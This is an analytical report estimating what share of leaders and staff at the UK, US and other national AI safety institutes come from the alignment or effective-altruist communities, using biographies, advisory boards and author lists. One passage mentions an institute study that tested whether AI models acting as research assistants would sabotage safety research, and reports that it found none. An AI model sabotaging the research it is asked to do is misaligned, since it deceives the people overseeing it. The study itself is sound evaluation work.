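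The objection to giving leaders more weight is that the result no longer describes the institute's composition. It tries to measure influence instead, and nobody knows the right weights. Suppose four of an institute's ten leaders and 16 of its other 90 staff have a community background. The unweighted share is 20%. Counting each leader as five people raises it to 26% (36 out of 140), and counting each as ten raises it to 29% (56 out of 190). An analyst could therefore get a higher figure by choosing a larger weight.

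Weighting staff by pay would partly reflect what they could earn elsewhere. In the red team's advertisement, salaries run from £65,000 at the lowest level to £145,000 at the highest, where £70,395 of the salary is a "technical allowance" on top of base pay. A policy official with the same authority but no allowance would count for about half as much. The Commission's list likewise puts research engineers in the same pay band as the head of testing.

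A weighted share would also change more sharply than a plain one as leaders came and went. Adam Beaumont was the institute's interim director in May 2026, but by the end of November de Zoete and Burnikell were its directors, and they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the example with a weight of five, replacing one leader who has a community background with one who doesn't would cut the weighted share from 26% to 22%, but the plain share only from 20% to 19%. Reporting the leaders separately, as four out of ten, is clearer and lets readers judge how much their seniority matters.

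## What the UK institute has disclosed about its staff

The British institute gave its most specific account of where its staff came from in September 2023, when it was 11 weeks old and called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that its research team included people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three alignment organisations: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley; the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI; and Redwood Research.

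Three of the five employers the Taskforce named were alignment organisations, but the share of researchers who came from them is unknown. The Taskforce didn't say how many people had worked at each organisation, and one person may have worked at several. A minister told Parliament that autumn that the Taskforce had 14 researchers. If the September team was about that size, the statement would be true if a single researcher, or 7% of the team, had worked at all three alignment organisations. It would also be true if all 14 had worked at one of the three and a couple of them had also been at DeepMind or Microsoft. Three different people, one from each alignment organisation, seems a more natural minimum, and would be about a fifth of the team.

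"Experience" is also vague and could cover an unpaid research visit as well as a job. The report was also a recruitment notice that linked to an application form, so Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce chair who wrote it, had a reason to name employers that AI researchers would admire.

The Taskforce was more precise about its partners. It had 11 by 30 October, according to its second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Four were alignment organisations: Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and ARC Evals, which later became METR. The others included a cybersecurity firm, Trail of Bits, and a biosecurity consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. The list suggests that the Taskforce went to the alignment community for help with some risks and to other specialists for the rest. Two people came on secondment from another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, but a job there wouldn't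 meet the strict definition because the organisation develops ways for the public to govern new technology.

The institute has since become vaguer about where its staff come from. On its website, it says only that its 100-plus technical staff have "experience from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", and names no employer. The "nonprofit labs" could be alignment groups such as Redwood or unrelated organisations such as medical research charities. For its policy, operations and strategy teams, the institute mentions Downing Street, the national security community, start-ups and large companies.

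### Years of experience

Hogarth preferred to measure the team by its total years of experience in frontier AI, meaning work on the most advanced models. He introduced the measure in the first report, after quoting former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's remark that no one in government could get the technology right. He meant a rising total to show that the British government was acquiring the expertise.

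| Date | Total years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 |
| September 2023 | 50 |
| October 2023 | 150 |
| January 2024 | 168 |

The first figure came from Nitarshan Rajkumar alone. He left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

None of this shows whether staff come from the alignment or effective-altruist communities. Five years at Redwood add as much to the total as five years at Microsoft. A graduate fresh from an alignment fellowship adds almost nothing to the total, but counts as one person under the broad definition. The total is also net of departures, so many people could have joined and left while it rose by 18 years between November and January.

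The 168-year total is hard to interpret even as a measure of expertise, because Hogarth didn't define frontier AI experience in any of these reports. It works out to about seven years for each of the 23 technical researchers of early 2024, which is a lot for such a young field. Geoffrey Irving, whom Hogarth introduced in the same report as one of the world's leading AI safety researchers, had eight years in machine learning. The total may have included part-time professors and advisers, or the institute may have counted experience generously.

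### The leaders

The institute does name its leaders, so anyone can look up their careers. The twelve people below are those it announced in late 2023, those who led it in mid-2024 and those who appeared on its website in late 2026, plus Adam Beaumont, who was interim director between the last two dates.

Jade Leung is the only one who meets the strict definition. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. The centre was then based at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford (GovAI, *Jade Leung*), where a job counts as a community post. The institute has described itself as involved in the "germination" of both effective altruism and AI alignment.

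The British institute's descriptions of Leung omit that job. In October 2023 the Taskforce introduced her as the head of OpenAI's governance work and recommended her doctoral thesis, and the institute's website now mentions OpenAI and her government posts. Someone who relied on those descriptions would have found no leader who met the strict definition. Short biographies tend to give the most recent or most famous employer, so they can easily omit a community job from five years earlier.

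Leung's classification is also debatable. GovAI studied policy rather than how to align a model, so a reader who sees it as an ordinary university research group would cut the strict count to zero. Her other links to effective altruism are social ties, which neither definition counts. The Centre for Effective Altruism edited the transcript of her 2018 talk, *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*. In 2021 she discussed "why AI is a great cause area for effective altruists" on a podcast, according to the episode notes (Clifford 2021, *Jade Leung*), though that doesn't establish that she called herself an effective altruist.

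David Krueger and Geoffrey Irving meet only the broad definition. When Krueger began helping the Taskforce plan its research, he led a Cambridge group that worked on deep learning and alignment. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years for his research, and his group also received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. He is now in Montreal and has held a Canadian research chair since 2025, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists him as a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Academic membership of a centre isn't necessarily a salaried job, so the table's strict count excludes him. Including him would raise that count for late 2023 from one to two.

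Irving is best known for debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too hard to check directly. He led alignment teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind. Before that, he worked on theorem proving at Google and on computational physics and geometry at Pixar and elsewhere, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. The broad definition includes him for his alignment research, but the strict one excludes him because neither OpenAI nor DeepMind counts as an alignment organisation.

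The two Oxford professors are harder to classify. Yarin Gal helped to develop Bayesian deep learning, which lets a neural network estimate how uncertain it is about an answer. That is useful for safety, but University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* doesn't describe it as alignment research. Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) announced the appointment of Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at the college who had worked with DeepMind since its early days. Some of that work trained language models to write statements that people with opposing opinions could endorse, and one could fairly call it alignment research. The table leaves both men out, but counting Summerfield would add one to the broad figures for 2024 and 2026.

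Rumman Chowdhury and Pawan Mudigonda had careers in AI with no evident tie to either community. Chowdhury ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and co-founded Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests of AI models. Mudigonda worked at Google DeepMind on the team behind AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves algorithms.

The remaining five came from government or business. Hogarth is a technology investor. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Nate Burnikell entered the civil service through an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds and worked on the pandemic and on housing Ukrainian refugees, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Beaumont was GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to his biography, *Adam Beaumont*. His career is the hardest of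 the five to check. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted he has little online presence, though his LinkedIn page mentions government jobs since 2007.

Henry de Zoete advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and then became digital director of the Vote Leave campaign (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He later founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers, and invested in more than a hundred start-ups, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. The closest he comes to a community tie is his role as senior adviser and visiting fellow at a university programme on AI policy (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*). The programme belongs to a general research school, so it doesn't count under either definition.

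| Leader | Main career before joining | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | GovAI, then OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| David Krueger | Alignment research at Cambridge | No | Yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | Alignment research at OpenAI and DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Yarin Gal | Machine learning at Oxford | No | No |
| Chris Summerfield | Neuroscience at Oxford, work with DeepMind | No | No |
| Rumman Chowdhury | AI ethics | No | No |
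| Pawan Mudigonda | Research at Google DeepMind | No | No |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investment | No | No |
| Oliver Ilott | Civil service | No | No |
| Adam Beaumont | Intelligence | No | No |
| Henry de Zoete | Politics and start-ups | No | No |
| Nate Burnikell | Civil service | No | No |

In all, one of the 12 meets the strict definition and three meet the broad one. The figures for each date are smaller still.

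| Date | Leaders | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Hogarth, Ilott, Gal, Krueger, Leung, Chowdhury | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Mid-2024 | Hogarth, Ilott, Gal, Leung, Irving, Summerfield | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Late 2026 | Hogarth, de Zoete, Burnikell, Leung, Summerfield, Mudigonda | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Of the six leaders in late 2023, only Hogarth and Leung still have a leading role. Krueger and Chowdhury had left by February 2024. In autumn 2025, Ilott moved up to a broader AI job in the department and Beaumont replaced him. Beaumont returned to GCHQ as de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. The AI Security Institute's *Yarin Gal* shows that Gal was still research director after the institute changed its name in February 2025, but he no longer appears among the leaders. Irving has left for a new organisation.

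Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons when she became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office, and was to take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. A strict count of staff might therefore exclude both her and the chair, Hogarth. None of the four other leaders in late 2026 meets either definition.

The change is clearer among the research leaders. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute described its research leadership as Irving, Summerfield, Gal and Leung, two of whom meet the broad definition. Neither of its research directors in late 2026, Summerfield and Mudigonda, meets it under the classification above. These groups are small, and the whole difference comes from two departures.

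### Why the leaders don't represent the rest

Even a random sample of 12 people would reveal little about a staff of more than 100. Three out of 12 is 25%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for a random sample of that size runs from about 5% to 57%. The leaders are also not a random sample. Governments choose directors for their experience of running things in Whitehall and chairs for their standing outside it, and neither job requires building tests for AI models.

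This could bias the figure in either direction. Leaders are mostly older than the researchers under them, and many began their careers before there were jobs in alignment. A 26-year-old engineer is much more likely to have gone through an alignment fellowship, so the share among leaders may be lower than the share among technical staff. But the institute may also have recruited a few famous safety researchers as leaders and hired ordinary software engineers to work under them, in which case the share among leaders would be higher.

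The next level down includes both kinds. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, founded and led the Harvard AI Safety Team as a student, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. He probably belongs in the broad count, though settling that would require a paper or training record from before he joined. He belongs in the strict count only if someone paid him for that kind of work. Konstantin Sietzy, a deputy director who runs one of the research units, spent almost a decade at the consultancy McKinsey working on health security and pandemic preparedness. AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy* adds that he sits on the boards of several non-profits in AI security and global health, but doesn't name them. On the public evidence, he meets neither definition.

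### The advisory board

The Taskforce announced seven initial members of its expert advisory board in September 2023. Since they weren't staff, they need a separate count.

Paul Christiano clearly meets the strict definition. He co-founded the Alignment Research Center and had earlier run OpenAI's language-model alignment team. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, meets the broad definition only because Open Philanthropy funded AI safety research by him and his colleagues in Montreal in 2017. That grant is unlikely to explain his place on the board.

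Three of the other five held national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The last two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who had interviewed Leung on his podcast. One of the seven therefore meets the strict definition and two meet the broad one, compared with three from national security.

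Another group advises the Alignment Project, the institute's grant scheme for alignment research. According to the AI Security Institute, the group includes Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University. The institute would naturally ask alignment researchers to assess alignment proposals, so Shlegeris's presence is not evidence of who works there.

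### What insiders have written

Insiders have written more about their colleagues' motives than their careers. Irving joined in April 2024 and described the staff in *Why I joined AISI* as "a great mixture between civil service, policy, ML, and other sciences". Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he had never worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously".

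The word "uniformly" describes what people care about, so it doesn't imply that everyone came from the same movement. An intelligence officer or a microbiologist can take AI seriously, and people who accept much lower pay to test AI systems for the government are likely to be worried about those systems, whatever they did before. Irving was in a good position to judge, since by the end he was dividing most of his time among most of the research teams, but he was also recruiting. Both essays end by inviting readers to apply, and neither gives a number.

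These accounts give better evidence of how recruits heard about the institute. In the second progress report, Hogarth described a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he learned that AI researchers had been telling their networks to join. Irving consulted many people before he accepted, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice for him. Hogarth also recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted that the Taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hiring him presumably made the next alignment researcher easier to persuade. This is consistent with a team that grew partly by personal recommendation, and for someone with Irving's career many of those recommendations would have come from alignment researchers. The accounts don't show how many others arrived in the same way, or how many answered an advertisement.

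Irving's departure may have lowered the share. He left to return to the Bay Area for family reasons, and remains an adviser. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from the institute's alignment team had helped to found a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Three of the seven founders listed in Resolution's announcement came from the institute: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. More members of the alignment team were to follow, and the organisation hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

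These departures came from the team whose members are most likely to meet the broad definition. Resolution's founders didn't say how many colleagues were joining them, but if 25 of 100 technical staff met the definition and six of those 25 left for Resolution, the share would fall from 25% to 20% (19 out of 94). The real effect could be smaller, because some of the alignment team came from pure mathematics or theoretical computer science, and the institute may have hired other alignment researchers to replace those who left.

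## What is known about staff in the United States and other countries

The US AI Safety Institute had seven named leaders by April 2024. The Commerce Department announced the director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, in February. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named the other five in April. Only Paul Christiano had a community background, and he meets both definitions, so the share is one in seven (14%) under either.

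| Leader | Post | Main career before joining | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House economic policy | No | No |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Research at NIST | No | No |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment research | Yes | Yes |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Government research agencies, University of Southern California | No | No |
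| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce Department | No | No |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Political philosophy at Stanford | No | No |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Technology policy | No | No |

Christiano clearly comes from the alignment community, since he co-founded the Alignment Research Center. Some NIST staff reportedly revolted when they heard he was about to be appointed.

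The others took more ordinary routes into a federal agency. Tabassi had spent most of her career at NIST, where she led work on its guidance for managing AI risks. Kelly had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. She joined Anthropic after she left the institute in 2025, but that doesn't count because a tie has to predate the government job. Latonero had advised the Partnership on AI, the United Nations and a Washington think tank, according to ExecutiveGov. Technology companies founded the Partnership on AI to discuss the responsible use of AI in general, so advising it doesn't count under either definition.

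The seven leaders had very different jobs. Tabassi was to lead the technical programmes, including research and model evaluations, according to ANSI (2024), the American standards body. Christiano was to design and conduct tests for abilities that might threaten national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. These two had the duties that most clearly included testing models. Christiano came from the alignment community and Tabassi from NIST. None of the other five came from the alignment or effective-altruist community. This is the pattern we would expect if alignment researchers mostly fill testing posts, but seven people are too few to establish that.

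### How many people work at the centre

Much less is known about staff below the leaders. NIST's page about the centre describes its work but gives no headcount or staff list. ABC News called the centre "tiny" in November 2026 but also gave no number.

The budget allows a rough guess at the number of staff. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the $10 million that Congress set aside would pay for at most 40 people, and fewer once the centre had bought computing time. The true number could be higher if other agencies lent staff or the Commerce Department found money elsewhere. In a team of 40, Christiano alone would make the strict share 2.5%.

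The Office of Personnel Management publishes federal workforce counts by agency and occupation, but these group the centre's staff with thousands of others at NIST and don't cover employees' earlier careers.

A staff directory would help more, and NIST publishes one for a neighbouring AI division. NIST's *AI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division Staff* lists names, email addresses and types of employment. In the division's Applied AI Research Group, 15 of the 35 people are federal employees, 18 are associates or contractors, and two have no label. If the centre had the same mix, the share of staff with a community background would depend heavily on who was counted. For example, five employees with that background would be 33% of the 15 federal employees but 14% of all 35 people.

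Even a full directory of this kind would leave out earlier careers. NIST has profile pages for some of the centre's staff, but the page for one research scientist lists only her job title and team. Anyone looking for a career history would need LinkedIn, a personal website or an outside organisation's biography.

One such biography comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. It describes a member of the centre's technical staff who studied computer science and mathematics at MIT, managed products at the training-data company Scale AI, and then held a technology policy fellowship in the House of Representatives. Scale AI was not founded for alignment or effective-altruist work. The fellowship might count as training under the broad definition if a community organisation ran it, but the biography doesn't name the sponsor, so the person's classification under that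 definition remains open.

### Probation and turnover

In early 2025, almost the entire American staff could have lost their jobs at once. On the first day of President Trump's second term, the Office of Personnel Management suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees on probation. Probation usually lasts a year, and employees are much easier to dismiss during it. Most of the institute's staff were on probation. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Kelly had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

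*On the US AI Safety Institute* (Hyperdimensional, 2025) described "virtually all" of the institute's staff as probationary. The mass dismissal of the institute's staff didn't happen. The newsletter reported that by 6 March the government had amended its memo to make clear that it was not directing agencies to fire probationary employees.

If nearly everyone was still on probation in early 2025, nearly everyone had started their current job within about the previous year. The seven leaders of April 2024 were therefore among the first arrivals, and most of their colleagues came later. Some of those colleagues may have come from elsewhere in government, since, according to the newsletter, employees who transfer between agencies also go on probation, as do some who are promoted into management. The probationary staff could therefore have included both career officials from other departments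 and researchers from alignment non-profits.

The threat may also have changed who stayed. People with good offers elsewhere had a reason to leave before being dismissed, and AI companies were competing for experienced testers. Alignment researchers and software engineers would probably both have found it easy to move. Four months later, the word "Safety" was removed from the institute's name, which may have put off some people who had joined to work on safety. ABC News reports that the centre has "experienced departures", but does not report how many people left or who they were.

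The centre has kept recruiting. While it was still called CAISI, NIST advertised for a research scientist to work there under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip some of the usual steps in comparing applicants. The scientist would study how AI systems behave in real-world settings, which someone could have learned to do at a university, a company or an alignment group. A staff list from February 2025 would miss everyone who has joined this way since then and include people who have left.

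Christiano's case shows how hard it is to keep a count current. NIST's profile of him still uses the institute's original name. When the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board, it credited him with experience at the centre under two administrations and described his work there in the present tense. So he stayed through the change of government and the first change of name, but he may have given up the post when he joined the board. If he has, the centre has lost the only one of its original leaders who meets either definition.

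### The directors of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the centre, but he was out within days. Burns belongs in the broad count because he had done alignment research, including leading a study at OpenAI of whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The strict definition excludes him unless Anthropic counts as a community organisation.

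*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official briefly explained the change, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The official didn't mention Anthropic, alignment or effective altruism.

According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The timing makes this plausible, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Even if the Post's account is right, it isn't evidence that the government was screening out alignment researchers or effective altruists, because the dispute with Anthropic would be reason enough to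 remove him.

Accounts also differ on whether Burns ever started. Mitchell writes that he was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else. The Post reported that officials asked him to resign as director, and NDTV reported that he left less than a week after taking office. Whether he belongs in a count of everyone who has ever worked at the centre depends on which account is right.

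His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He then spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government, according to MeriTalk. That career meets neither definition.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary", but the department's statement in April had presented him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't done so by early November, according to ABC News.

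| Head of the centre | Time in post | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to early 2025 | No | No |
| Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026, if he started | No | Yes |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | No | No |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | No | No |

Of the ten people who comprise the original seven leaders and the three heads from 2026, one meets the strict definition and two meet the broad one. Without Burns, only one of the other nine meets either definition. These figures leave out Andrew Kane. NIST (2026) named him as chief of staff in a March presentation, which covered the centre's current work but not his earlier career.

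The leadership changes are probably weak evidence about the technical staff, because the department can replace a director in a week but needs months to recruit a testing team. But a director also approves new hires, and an applicant from Anthropic might reasonably have decided after April that joining the centre was a risky career move. This could lower the broad share over time even if no existing staff left.

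### Institutes in other countries

Most other governments built their institutes inside existing organisations. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also works on cybersecurity and runs national computing exams. The first director, Akiko Murakami, had researched language technology at IBM Japan and then led data work at the insurer Sompo Japan. The institute names its senior people, but that list doesn't cover the officials and specialists from partner agencies.

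Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre's head, Lam Kwok Yan, is a professor of computer science specialising in security. Universities usually publish academics' biographies and papers, so the careers of Singapore's senior researchers should be easier to check than those of American federal employees. Less information is likely to be public about engineers and administrators.

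South Korea opened its institute that November inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. He had also worked on AI ethics, which covers topics such as fairness and responsibility and usually isn't alignment research.

Canada's institute, also launched in November 2024, is more spread out. It belongs to the federal innovation department, but much of its research goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics. CIFAR chose Catherine Régis, a law professor in Montreal, and Nicolas Papernot, who studies the security and privacy of machine learning in Toronto, to direct its part of the programme. CIFAR also names the researchers it funds, who are grant holders rather than institute staff.

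Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and put it in the industry department. The government's online directory lists senior officials and their posts, which is not enough to tell whether anyone comes from the alignment or effective-altruist communities. An early count would also cover only the first few hires.

The EU's AI Office is the hardest to compare with the others because it is a regulator as well as a testing body. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its first director, Lucilla Sioli, is an economist who had spent most of her career at the Commission and already ran its AI policy. The EU's staff directory lists managers and their units but not their earlier careers. Only one of the office's units focuses mainly on AI safety. Others work on areas such as regulation, robotics and support for European companies.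 An office-wide share of staff from the alignment and effective-altruist communities would therefore mostly reflect the careers of people whose work has little to do with testing advanced models.

| Body | Host | Leader | Earlier field | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology agency | Akiko Murakami | Language technology, insurance data | No | No |
| Singapore | University | Lam Kwok Yan | Computer security | No | No |
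| South Korea | State laboratory | Kim Myung-joo | Information security | No | No |
| Canada (CIFAR programme) | Research funder | Catherine Régis | Law | No | No |
| Canada (CIFAR programme) | Research funder | Nicolas Papernot | Machine-learning security | No | No |
| EU | European Commission | Lucilla Sioli | Economics, EU policy | No | No |

Judged by their main careers, none of the six meets either definition. The "No" entries under the broad definition are less certain, because a single grant from a community funder can qualify someone, as it did Yoshua Bengio on the British advisory board. One of the academics might be added to the broad count if funders' records show such a grant.

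### Whether the British pattern carries over

Finding none out of six is weak evidence by itself. If a quarter of all such leaders had a community background and these six were a random draw, the chance of finding none would still be 18%. The way these bodies recruit is a better reason to expect a lower share than in Britain.

The British institute hired most of its technical staff from outside government, with special permission to appoint them quickly and extra pay for technical skills. An institute inside an existing agency can start with people who already work there. Suppose a quarter of outside hires have a community background and nobody who transfers from the host agency does. The share of all staff with that background would be 25% at an institute that recruits everyone from outside, and 5% at one that takes four-fifths of its staff from its host.

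The assumption about transfers is a little too strong, because a university or a large agency may already employ someone with an old grant or fellowship. The share among outside hires would probably also vary by country. Alignment organisations are concentrated around San Francisco and in London and Oxford, and most of their research and discussion is in English. An institute in Tokyo or Seoul that advertised the same jobs would probably attract fewer applicants from them.

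The United States falls somewhere in between. Tabassi came from NIST, which houses the centre, but the centre also hired Christiano and the Scale AI recruit from the labour market Britain used. It is closer to many alignment organisations and AI companies than the institutes in Tokyo and Brussels are, so applicants should be easier to find. But it has less money and no programme with alignment in its name, and in 2026 one candidate apparently lost the directorship because of a job at Anthropic.

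Canada may be the most similar to Britain. Montreal has Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded and where David Krueger also works, and Canada's AI safety institute has helped fund Britain's Alignment Project. But if the safety institute pays alignment researchers mainly through grants, it could support a lot of alignment research while employing very few people from that community.

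## What author lists and training-programme records can show

The British and American institutes rarely name the researchers and engineers who work below their leaders. However, many of those people are listed as authors on research papers, and some attended training programmes that track their graduates' careers. Researchers can look up the earlier jobs of people named on an institute's papers, or use alumni records to find people from the alignment and effective-altruist communities who later joined an institute. Both methods can identify staff who appear on no official list.

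### Counting from published papers

A researcher counting from papers would collect everything an institute published in one year, list the authors who gave the institute as their affiliation, and trace where each had worked, studied or trained before joining. Two people would then classify the careers independently, and the researcher would report how often they agreed. Frequent disagreement would mean the result depended heavily on who did the classifying.

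The UK's AI Security Institute is a convenient place to try this because it labels its blog posts with a date and a topic or team name. A full year of posts is better than a few months, since one event can dominate a short period. For example, UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) reports that the institute took ten papers to a single machine-learning conference.

The researcher also has to merge repeated names. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had ten authors, five of whom gave the institute as an affiliation. A related 2026 paper had eight authors, again with five from the institute. Three of the institute authors appear on both papers, so the total is seven, not ten.

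### A trial with two British papers

Two of the institute's papers from spring 2026, one on persuasion and one on alignment, came from different teams. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the Human Influence team, found AI systems more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the Red Team, tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants, and found no case of it.

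Each paper has five authors from the institute, and no one is listed on both. The alignment paper doesn't give its authors' affiliations, but the institute published it as its own work, so the count below includes all five as staff. Public biographies cover the earlier careers of three of the persuasion paper's authors and four of the alignment paper's.

Classifying people from their biographies takes a lot of judgement, so the table gives a range wherever counting only clear cases would produce a different number from counting plausible cases as well.

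| | Persuasion paper | Alignment paper | Both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from the institute | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Careers traced | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Meet the strict definition | 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Meet the broad definition | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 6 |

One author on the alignment paper wrote "I'm an aspiring effective altruist" on an old personal homepage, which clearly meets the strict definition. Another had an internship at an alignment organisation, according to a biography from MATS, the alignment training programme. The internship is enough for the broad definition, but the strict one requires a paid post, and the biography doesn't mention pay.

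The other two authors are harder to classify. Xander Davies, who leads the Red Team, probably belongs in the broad count, but this is unproven. According to MATS, the fourth author had worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, and on ways to govern AI through computer hardware. Many alignment researchers study interpretability, but so do people with no interest in alignment. The biography lists no earlier employer that might show whether the fourth author came from the alignment community.

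None of the three persuasion authors meets the strict definition on this evidence. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, one had studied political communication and worked on online safety at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, and another had published on subjects including alignment, bias and hate speech. The second person belongs in the broad count if the alignment work came before the job and was a real part of their research. The third, research director Chris Summerfield, is also a borderline case because of his earlier work on language models.

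The alignment paper has the higher share under either reading. Under the cautious reading, two of its four traced authors meet the broad definition, compared with none of the three on the persuasion paper. Under the generous reading, all four do, compared with two of the three. We would expect this difference from what the two teams study, but the numbers are tiny. If the two cases from the cautious reading were distributed at random among the seven traced authors, both would be on the alignment paper 29% of the time.

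The three untraced authors widen the range further. If none of them meets the broad definition and the cautious reader is right, two of the ten authors meet it, or 20%. If all three meet it and the generous reader is right, the share is 90%. Under the strict definition, the share runs from 10% to 50%. Even a perfect count of these ten authors would cover less than a tenth of the AI Security Institute's technical staff of more than 100.

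### How far two readers might agree

The cautious and generous readers agree about only three of the seven traced authors under the broad definition, or 43%. They would have agreed fairly often by chance. Researchers allow for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The cautious reader says yes to two authors and the generous reader to six, so they would agree about 35% of the time by chance. Their kappa is about 0.1, which is very poor. Under the strict definition they disagree only about the internship, and kappa rises to about 0.6.

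These two readers are deliberately extreme, and real readers would probably agree more often. But most of their disagreement is about what counts as alignment research. Before classifying a year's authors, it would help to write down which topics qualify and how much work on them a person must have done. Readers could then practise on a few careers from outside the sample.

Who counts as staff can matter just as much. The three persuasion authors whose careers have been traced all listed both the institute and the University of Oxford as affiliations. Someone with two affiliations might be a full-time employee finishing a doctorate or a professor who spends a day a week in government. If the count included only people who listed the institute alone, the persuasion paper would provide no evidence, because the careers of the two authors who did so have not been traced.

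The traced careers are also not a random sample, so the share of them with a community background could be too high. All four traced careers on the alignment paper come from biographies on MATS's website, and the MATS page for the Red Team shows that the team's staff mentor trainees there. Mentoring after joining the institute doesn't count as a community background, but people with older ties to alignment groups are probably more likely to become mentors, which makes their careers easier to find. A former bank engineer who never mentors may have no biography online.

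### Who author lists leave out or wrongly include

Policy and operations staff rarely sign research papers, so an author list covers technical staff at best. It can even miss people who run technical work. Nate Burnikell, the institute's chief strategy officer and a career civil servant, previously led its research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, but a count of authors would include him only if he had signed their papers.

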